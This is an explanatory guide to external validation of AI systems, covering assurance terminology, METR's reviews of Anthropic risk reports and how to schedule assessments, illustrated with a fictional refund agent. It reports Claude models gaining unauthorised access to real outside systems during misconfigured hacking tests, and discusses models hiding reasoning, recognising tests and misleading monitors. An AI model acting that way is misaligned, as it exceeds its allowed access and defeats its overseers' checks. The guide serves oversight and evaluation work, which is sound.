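# External validation of AI systems: scheduling independent assessment and using its results in release decisions

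## What external validation is and how it differs from audit and certification

In external validation, a body outside the organisation that built an AI system checks whether the system, or a claim about it, meets stated criteria under stated conditions. This body, the assessor, may test a model, review a company's argument that the model is safe, or examine how the company works. The company is usually a developer, which builds an AI model or system and decides whether to release it. Sometimes it is a deployer, which uses someone else's model in its own product or work.

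Food producers, aircraft makers and listed companies have been subject to outside checks for decades. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, only a few AI developers took part in such checks, all by choice. The practice grew in 2026. In September, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators much the same access as their own employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By mid-October, Anthropic had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that there were many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

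Anthropic gives external assessors access because it wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An assessor can study that material and publish a reasoned conclusion. If the work is good, it gives the public assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim they cannot check alone.

In medical statistics, "external validation" has a narrower meaning. Researchers who build a model to predict, say, which patients will develop sepsis first test it on records from their own hospital. They then validate it externally by testing it on data from a new site. Only the data must come from outside, so the original team can run the test itself. A hospital that reads "externally validated" in a sales brochure should ask which sense the seller means.

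### The four parts of an assessment

Larch, a fictional company, sells an agent that answers customers' messages for online shops. The agent can look up orders and pay refunds of up to £100 without anyone's approval. Larch buys access to the agent's language model from a large AI company rather than training its own, and adds instructions, a link to each shop's order records and some fixed rules. Larch is thus a deployer of the model and the developer of the agent.

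Any assessment has four parts: a claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose Larch claims to a shop that customers cannot talk the agent into a refund that the shop's rules forbid. This claim is too vague to check, so someone has to set a criterion, such as that the agent gives way no more than five times in 1,000 English-language conversations in which a tester presses for a forbidden refund. The evidence is the transcripts and the refund log. The conclusion, addressed to shops considering buying the agent, is that version 3.2 gave way three times and met the criterion, and that they may rely on this result.

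The scheme comes from accountancy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, is the national edition of an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. Under it, a practitioner gathers enough evidence of good enough quality to express a conclusion, which must raise the confidence of intended users other than the party responsible for the matter. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, counts five elements instead of four because it lists the three-party relationship separately and asks for a written report.

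Most problems start with the criteria. ICAEW's *The five elements* says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Larch's criteria would be incomplete for a shop with French-speaking customers, and they would not be neutral if Larch had picked the limit of five after seeing the score of three. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Without agreed criteria, an expert can still give Larch useful opinions about its agent, but the shop has nothing to check them against.

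### Five words that people mix up

| Term | Meaning | In Larch's case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any measurement or judgement of a system's properties | A tester counts three forbidden refunds in 1,000 attempts |
| Validation | A check of whether a system or claim meets stated criteria under stated conditions | An assessor compares the three with the limit of five and confirms the claim for version 3.2 in English |
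| Audit | A systematic examination against defined criteria that ends in a reported conclusion | An auditor goes through a year of change records and reports that Larch skipped its own tests before 6 of 46 updates |
| Certification | A formal statement by an assessor that something meets defined requirements, usually for a limited period | A certification firm states that Larch's testing procedures meet a named standard, for three years |
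| Assurance | Justified confidence in a claim, for someone who cannot check it alone | A shop owner who has seen none of the transcripts has good reason to rely on the refund claim |

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency NIST, treats testing as one method of evaluation among many, and verification and validation as evaluations with a particular goal. Verification checks whether the builders met their specification, while validation checks whether the product suits its intended use, which nobody can judge without knowing the user. For example, Larch's specification sets a cap of £100, and a test can verify that the cap works. But the agent may be useless for most returns at a shop that sells £900 sofas, so it would fail validation there despite passing verification.

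ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of two international standards bodies, distinguishes verification from validation by the kind of claim being checked. Verification confirms that a claim is true, typically a claim about results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. "External validation" in the broad sense covers both kinds of check when an outsider carries them out. The terminology is unlikely to settle soon, because NIST lists its testing standard as a draft outline, which a standards committee would still have to take up.

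An audit can be a form of external validation when an outsider does it and the claim concerns a company's practices. It differs from other forms in following a systematic procedure. ISO/IEC require the auditor to settle the requirements before starting, and in Brundage and colleagues' account, auditors examine an organisation's activities and records as well as its technology. A single well-designed test of the refund claim is validation but not an audit.

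"Assurance" causes the most confusion, because writers also use it for the work that produces the confidence, and they disagree about what that work is. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a review of past outcomes, often punitive, and assurance as a constructive examination of process and outcomes throughout a system's life. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) nearly reverses which term has the higher standing. It suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" better describes a product team's checks of its own work, since "audit" implies some independence. It is safer to use "assurance" only for the result, because any of these procedures can fail to produce justified confidence.

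In certification, an assessor reviews the findings of tests or an audit, decides whether they show that a standard has been met, and issues the decision as a formal statement. This adds no new evidence. ISO/IEC use "certification" only for statements by third parties; Larch's own statement that it meets a standard is a "declaration". According to ISO/IEC, neither is a legal guarantee. Accreditation applies to the assessors themselves. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, confirms that a firm can test, inspect or certify competently and impartially.

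### First, second and third party

Larch's own tests are first-party checks. A trial by a shop that wants to buy the agent is a second-party check, because the shop has an interest as a user. In a third-party check, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

Under ISO/IEC's definitions, even an outside consultant performs a first-party check when acting for Larch and under Larch's control. So does an investor in the product. A regulator that enforces consumer protection law can count as a second party because it represents the product's users.

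Other writers define a third party more loosely. For Kim and colleagues, it is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. The accountancy body ICAEW goes further in one respect, accepting a "three-party relationship" inside one organisation, where the practitioner reports to the board on management's operations. A board can therefore receive assurance from within the organisation, whereas external validation requires an outside assessor by definition. These labels do not determine how independent an assessor remains once money and contracts are involved.

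### Release decisions at frontier developers

A release decision is the choice to release a system or an update, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it. Larch makes one whenever it changes its agent. These decisions have more serious consequences and require more paperwork for the makers of frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

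Most external validation starts from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes the usual sequence. The developer's staff first test whether a model crosses a threshold, for example by giving substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test whether those work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

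The results appear in two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report gives the developer's argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose.

Outsiders can take part at either stage, and the Forum distinguishes three roles for them. Some confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow. Others challenge the same safety claim using methods they choose themselves. A third group supplies expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which the Forum concedes is less about evaluating claims. Only the first two roles are clearly external validation. This distinction is easy to miss when a developer thanks "external testers" in a system card without saying what they did.

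Some evidence suggests that outside testing changes what developers ship. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. Several of the paper's authors work for assessors and have an interest in this conclusion, but the cases come from government testing.

### Who does the assessing

Private evaluators do much of the specialised work on frontier models. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Anthropic also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, among its evaluators.

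Government teams in the UK and US have tested AI models before release. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed body for the safety of advanced AI. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST.

A company like Larch is more likely to be assessed by an accounting, consulting or certification firm. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, although third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells a service that tests algorithms, models and datasets. According to the roadmap, no UKAS-accredited body issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and buyers had little way to tell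 good certificates from bad ones.

### Hard cases

A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its failures, can be a third party under ISO/IEC's definitions even when the developer pays it, if it chooses its methods and reaches its own conclusion. If the developer picks the targets, directs the work and decides what the findings mean, the red team is an extension of the developer's staff and its work is a first-party check. To be more than an evaluation, the work must also apply a criterion and reach a conclusion, so a list of 40 successful attacks is evidence but still only an evaluation. The accounting standard similarly excludes consulting from assurance work.

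Suppose next that a large investor tests the model with its own skilled engineers. They would count as a third party under Kim and colleagues' definition, since they sit outside the team. They would not under ISO/IEC's, and Anthropic's conditions for evaluators rule out equity in the company under evaluation. The stricter reading is better here, because a bad result would cost the investor money. If the investor also builds products on the model, it has a user interest as well, which does not help it qualify as a third party. Its tests may be excellent, but they cannot replace an outsider's.

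A government institute that has signed a confidentiality agreement is harder to classify. The institute may be free to reach any conclusion even if it has no right to publish it, so its check can be third-party. The check is second-party if the institute is testing on behalf of a ministry that wants to buy the model or a regulator that protects the model's users. The agreement limits who receives the conclusion, which is the last part of the assessment. The developer and the government may gain assurance, but the public gains only what the agreement allows to be published. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence whether such results are published at all.

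Finally, a university group runs a public benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on a model that anyone can buy, without the developer's help. The group is as independent as an assessor can be, but a score of 71% on its own is only an evaluation, because it isn't compared with a claim or criterion. It becomes validation if the developer has advertised 80% and the group checks that figure under the same conditions. Those conditions matter a good deal, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* observes that consistent practices for making such tests valid and reproducible are only beginning to emerge. The group also has only a customer's access, so it would miss a danger in a version that the developer uses in-house.

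### One version, one date

Larch's result applies to version 3.2 as tested in, say, March. In April the AI company replaces the model underneath the agent, in May Larch rewrites the instructions, and in June the shop lets the agent hand out vouchers. The figure of three refunds in 1,000 attempts is still correct for March, but nobody knows whether it holds for the agent customers are talking to in July.

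NIST treats all evaluation results as time-bound and expects this to be a bigger problem for AI than for most technology, because a system's surroundings change and some systems change too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that some conclusions remain valid for days or weeks. They also found that outside assessments were one-off, and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving assessors access to reassess them.

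Timing is also a problem for frontier models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model in training, shortly before its public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using earlier versions for months. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it offers the longer engagements it recommends, but the point about timing holds regardless. A developer that wants to use outside evidence in its release decisions has to arrange to have evidence about the version it is about to release before it makes each decision.

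## What is examined: model, product, safety argument or company

Before hiring an assessor, a developer has to decide whether the assessor will examine a model checkpoint, a product in use, the developer's written argument that its system is safe, or the company as a whole. A good result for one of these can hide a serious fault in another. The language model under Larch's agent may do well in every safety test, but the agent may still refund the wrong customer because a shop's order records contain duplicates. The agent may pass a thorough test of its refunds while a former Larch employee still has a password that unlocks the agent's instructions.

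### A model checkpoint

Assessors run two main kinds of test on a checkpoint. A capability test measures whether the model can do something dangerous. A safeguard test measures whether the developer's protections keep people from getting the model's help with it.

Suppose a safety framework demands stronger safeguards for any model that can break into a company's network without expert guidance. A capability test might go like this:

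1. Security experts work out which steps of a break-in would stop an amateur. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger.
2. They write tasks that require the hard steps, say 40 of them on a practice network, and decide in advance what score counts as crossing the threshold.
3. The developer switches off the safeguards. Otherwise the testers could not tell a model that refuses from a model that does not know how.
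4. The testers give the model tools, such as a command line, and let it try each task several times.
5. They score the attempts, read transcripts to look for cheating and broken tasks, and compare the score with the threshold.

A high score is fairly easy to interpret because the model has done the tasks, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts. Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called it plausible that the model could reliably finish hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts.

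A safeguard test starts from the assumption that the model has the dangerous ability:

1. The developer turns on every protection it plans to ship, such as the model's training to refuse, filters that block suspicious conversations, and bans on abusive accounts.
2. The assessor sets a criterion, for instance that skilled testers must get no usable help with 20 forbidden tasks in 200 hours of trying.
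3. The testers attack. They disguise requests, split them into harmless-looking parts or pose as security staff.
4. An expert checks whether the answers would work, since a model that gives in may still give useless instructions.
5. The developer repairs the holes, and the testers attack the repaired version.

If the testers fail, the developer knows that these people could not get through in 200 hours. A larger group with more time might.

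Developers usually run both kinds of test themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can confirm the developer's claims, apply independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. Confirmation can mean rerunning the 40 tasks with the same prompts and scoring. This exposes scoring errors and results that change when someone rewords a prompt slightly. Because reruns are expensive, assessors tend to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They can also review the method without running anything, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise tests real attacks or only puzzle-solving. Such a review cannot catch a bug that appears only when the test runs. If the test measures the wrong thing, though, even an accurate rerun will produce the same misleading score.

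Outside expertise matters most in specialised or classified fields, where a developer may lack the data or staff to write a good test.

The Forum suggests that confirming selected results may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that independent tests become more useful as a model gets close. The Forum represents developers and leaves the timing and depth of outside work to them. Its approach is a reasonable way to use scarce assessors, but the developer's own tests determine how far from a threshold the model seems to be. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will only have selected results confirmed when the model needs independent testing. Occasional independent tests of models that seem safe would guard against this mistake.

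### A product in use

Larch did not build the model its agent runs on, so testing a checkpoint of that model covers little of what Larch is responsible for. A fault in something Larch added, such as the link to order records, can cost a shop money even if the model is safe.

Singapore tried out product testing in 2025. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and the government agency IMDA matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it. The organisers drew four practical lessons:

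- Testers should start from the risks that matter in the product's own setting.
- They should expect to create test data, because ready-made data rarely fits.
- They should examine intermediate steps as well as final answers. Larch's agent could correctly refuse a refund after looking up the wrong order, and only a check of the lookup would reveal the fault.
- They can use language models to grade large numbers of answers, provided that people design and check the grading carefully.

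The organisations volunteered, so the pilot is better evidence that such tests are practical than it is of how many faults the tests would find in an average product.

Kim and colleagues cover more of a product's history. They set five requirements for third-party assurance. It should examine both how the system was built and what it does. It should cover every stage from the original idea to monitoring, and everyone involved, including the people the system affects. It should also give assessors clear instructions, end in concrete recommendations, and have evidence that the method itself works. They find that most existing approaches lack this evidence.

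Their prototype has four parts: a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for finding out whether those people did their jobs, a grid for scoring the work and its results against good practice, and a template for the final report. At Larch, an assessor might ask the engineers why they chose a cap of £100, shop staff what they do about a mistaken refund, and customers whether they can reach a person. These interviews could reveal that staff had never learned how to reverse a payment, which a test of 1,000 conversations would not show.

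Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They concluded that the method was usable in both places and could find problems specific to each system, but needed more flexibility and attention to timing. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. The research team ran both trials itself, and the experts judged how useful the method seemed without having used it on their own systems. Nobody has yet shown that using the method improves products.

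Product assessments are also limited because each covers only one product built on a model. Larch's agent talks only about orders, so an assessor who tests it learns almost nothing about what the same model could do for a hacker who buys direct access. The assessor's findings also wouldn't apply if another company put the model into a tool that pays insurance claims.

### The developer's safety argument

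No single test can show that a frontier model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Developers therefore write an argument that combines test results with facts about training, safeguards and past models. The Frontier Model Forum calls an outside check of such an argument a holistic review. Reviewers check the reasoning from evidence to conclusion for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

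Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first three, it rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence adequately, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. These ratings can differ, because a claim can be true even when the argument for it is bad.

The October 2025 review concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that the models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company went through nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its general reasons for confidence were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

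METR read the report without redactions, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would conceal a dangerous ability. In its answers, Anthropic at first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because monitoring a model's written reasoning won't reveal suspicious thoughts that the model has learned to leave out.

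METR's main criticism, a related one, was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down, and might recognise a test in the same way. Anthropic's evidence that the model could not hide complex plans did not rule this out. Anthropic fixed many problems between drafts, and METR's list shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9, although some of the final issues were new. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because it considered the model too limited to do much damage. But it managed to interview only one employee and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

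By March 2026 the model under review was Claude Opus 4.6, which was considerably more capable. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages withheld from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had two major objections. It doubted that Anthropic's tests for bad goals were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests and because other people had seen minor misbehaviour that the tests missed. It also found little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, which Anthropic had supported mainly with a small survey of its own staff.

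Reviewers can learn from private correspondence with a company. Anthropic published a worrying result from an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task during normal work, then told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

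METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of the argument's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. It also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### A conclusion that the evidence did not support

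In May 2026 METR examined a different argument, about models that can do scientific research without people. Such a model might speed up dangerous work, including the development of still more capable AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It argued, roughly, that Opus 4.6 could not take over AI research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Since Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it concluded that the risk was very low there too.

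Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company shared the survey questions, a summary of its follow-up with respondents, an internal review and some results from its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

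The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have supported the words "very low".

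METR found other problems with the survey. An introductory line told staff that their answers would be a main input in ruling a higher capability level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer above the lowest category. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and four ended up in the lowest category. The fifth never answered the question directly, yet the report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was also sceptical of such surveys in general, because its experiments with software developers had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work.

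Anthropic's reasoning had two gaps that a better survey would not have closed. It had considered only full automation, but AI research could also become dramatically faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people just chose the direction. Anthropic also needed an argument, ideally with evidence, that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology.

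METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own measurements of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, which it judged "inadequate to establish" the claim.

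A shop owner could be in the same position with Larch. Suppose Larch offers a survey of its own engineers as proof that the agent rarely pays forbidden refunds. The owner agrees that the agent is safe, but only because they have checked the refund log every week for half a year. If Larch offered a similar survey for a new version next month, the owner would have no reason to accept it as proof.

This is the most useful finding in the five reviews for release decisions. METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion depended on evidence that came partly from months of public use, which a developer does not have when deciding whether to release a new model. The agreement also covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would miss that the method behind the conclusion could not safely be reused.

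### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report covered February to July 2026 and ran to 186 pages. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about this risk into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, a possibility METR had raised in both of its sabotage reviews.

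METR published its review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of the report. Reviewers in this position can check whether the conclusions follow from the facts the developer reports, but they can do little to check the facts themselves. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

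The November review covered automated research again, but METR had much more information this time. Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive internal data as part of a longer assessment inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

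This threshold concerns acceleration, which METR had found missing from the February argument. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions. Overall progress in AI capabilities must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause. Roughly, progress that used to take a year would take six months.

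Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Its central estimate in the unpublished version of the report was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

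METR was right about the wording, because nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to separate 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own later estimate was also about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. "Not yet by a factor of 2" presents an estimate on the boundary as if it were clearly below it.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders cannot determine whether the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*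 (2026).

METR's two findings are compatible because developers set early warning thresholds below the point of real danger, so a model can cross one while the risk of catastrophe is still low. But the requirements in a safety framework depend on thresholds, so a developer that considers only the reassuring overall verdict may miss the finding that should change what it does next. A reviewer should therefore report separately how large the risk is and whether the model has crossed a threshold.

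### The company as a whole

A safety argument contains only what the developer knows and chooses to include. An assessor has to examine the company to find out whether its staff follow their own rules, or would notice if something went wrong.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk. Misuse is deliberate, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks. Unintended behaviour includes harmful errors and the pursuit of a wrong goal. Information security concerns the theft of a model or of users' data. The last category, "emergent social phenomena", includes chatbots that make self-harm easier and addiction to AI. In each category, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

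Tests of a checkpoint deal mainly with misuse and unintended behaviour. They do not show whether someone could steal the model's files, which would let the thief run it without the developer's filters. Addiction may show up only in the behaviour of many people over months. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole from a part, such as concluding that a company is safe because its model did well in a test. In their view, risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and how people govern both.

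Risk can also arise before any release, when a developer's staff give a new model access to the company's code. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

An examination of a model can miss failures in the safeguards around it. In the chemical and biological weapons section of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A test of the model's knowledge of chemistry would not have found the gap, but an auditor who compared the company's documented safeguards with its records of what was running might have.

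The other failure happened during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and connected to the open internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A score for hacking ability would not have shown that the models' targets were real.

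Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. Preparing for outside review seems to have helped here before the reviewers had read anything.

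Examining the company can also miss faults in the product. Larch could have careful records, trained staff and a sensible procedure for approving updates, and still release an agent that fails when given one cleverly worded request. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may cover only part of a company if other audits cover the rest. For a small firm like Larch, a product test and a short check of who can change the agent's instructions would probably be a better use of money than a full audit.

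The fourth incident is a reason to examine a frontier developer itself before relying on its safety argument. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the sabotage argument for that model in March, it drew some confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents. That statement was accurate, because the January incident had happened in a test. But neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the incident at the time, and Anthropic would not learn of it for another five months. In its first review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that its reports of having found none would be stronger evidence.

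## When assessments take place and how long their results hold

Anthropic's January incident weakened METR's March conclusion about Opus 4.6 even though the model had not changed. More often, a result goes out of date because the system changes. A developer and its assessor should therefore agree in advance when the next assessment will happen and what would make the last one out of date.

### By the calendar, by event and all the time

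A calendar assessment takes place on a fixed date, and an event assessment takes place because something has changed or gone wrong. A continuous check is a program that monitors a running system and raises an alarm. Brundage and colleagues recommend using all three and matching each to how fast its subject changes.

Assessment on fixed dates suits governance, safety culture and much of security, which change slowly and can get worse without any single event that would prompt a review. At Larch, for example, staff could stop reading the change records without anyone announcing it. Fixed dates also stop a company from postponing an assessment until a better moment. Audits under the Illinois AI law are annual, and METR designed its study of AI agents inside four large developers to be repeated periodically, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The drawback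 is that a company knows the date and can tidy up beforehand.

Events suit anything that a single decision can transform. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, lists three moments for testing a model again:

- The model beats the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, during training or after release.
- The developer changes the system significantly. It might add web search, train the model further for a special field, let it read longer documents, or allow customers to fine-tune it, which means training it on their own data.
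- Someone outside the company finds a way to get more out of the model or to get around its safeguards.

The last of these is easy to forget because it happens without the developer doing anything. If a stranger publishes a phrase that gets shop agents to issue refunds, Larch's result from March immediately loses much of its value. Brundage and colleagues add incidents to the list.

Continuous checks suit live behaviour and configuration, which can change within hours. A program can detect that refunds have doubled since Tuesday, or that the agent's instructions differ from the approved text. But it measures only what someone chose to measure, and a model may mislead it. Anthropic tested new monitors on three of its cybersecurity incidents and found that those that read a model's reasoning would have missed the worst incident. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and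 the monitor treated this as true. Outsiders should therefore test the monitors too. METR has done this at Anthropic and OpenAI, spending three weeks on each company's system and finding new weaknesses in both.

A continuous check is also a first-party check if only the developer sees the readings. To make it part of external validation, Larch would have to let an assessor verify the program and receive its alarms directly.

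### A year at Larch

In the year that the auditor examined, Larch updated its agent 46 times, or about every eight days. Suppose it now groups its changes into one release every 14 days and draws up this calendar:

| When | Check | Responsible at Larch | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | A program compares the live model version, instructions and tools with the approved ones, and counts refunds | Engineer on call | The agent stops paying refunds and passes requests to shop staff |
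| Every 14 days, before a release | Larch runs 200 test conversations and records what has changed | Head of engineering | The old version stays in use |
| January | An outside auditor reviews who can change the agent and whether staff followed the release procedure | Operations manager | Larch removes any wrong access within a day and repeats the review in April |
| March, June, September, December | An outside firm runs 1,000 conversations on the version about to go live | Product manager | Larch delays the release |
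| April, when the AI company replaces the underlying model | The firm repeats the 1,000 conversations with the new model | Head of engineering | Larch keeps the old model as long as it can, then switches refunds off |
| August, when Larch starts selling to French shops | The firm runs 1,000 conversations in French | Product manager | The French launch waits |
| Any day on which the agent pays more than £100, pays ten forbidden refunds within a week, or runs on instructions that nobody approved | An outside investigator examines the logs | Managing director | Refunds stay off until the investigator has reported |

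The tests are quarterly, as in AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. They take place before a release so that a bad result can still stop it. The incident triggers contain numbers because, without them, people who are losing sales will argue about whether an event is serious. The managing director is responsible for incidents because the head of engineering would otherwise have to investigate a release they had approved.

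Six outside tests and an audit may be more than a small company can afford. If Larch could pay for only three tests, it should keep those for the new model and the French launch, and the September test before the Christmas rush. A new model or language will usually change the agent more than three months of small edits would.

### How fast a result goes out of date

A simple division shows how little of the year the quarterly tests cover. Each version is in use for 14 days, and the outside firm tests one version in each 91-day quarter:

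14 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.15

So customers talk to the tested version for about 15% of the quarter, and for the other 77 days they talk to a version that no outsider has tested. At Larch's old pace of one update every eight days, the tested version's share would have been about 9%.

Larch reaches even 15% only if the result is ready on the day the version goes live. If the firm starts work that day and needs ten days to report, Larch has a result for the current version on only 4 days out of 91, or about 4% of the time. If the work takes longer than 14 days, the report always describes a version that Larch has already replaced.

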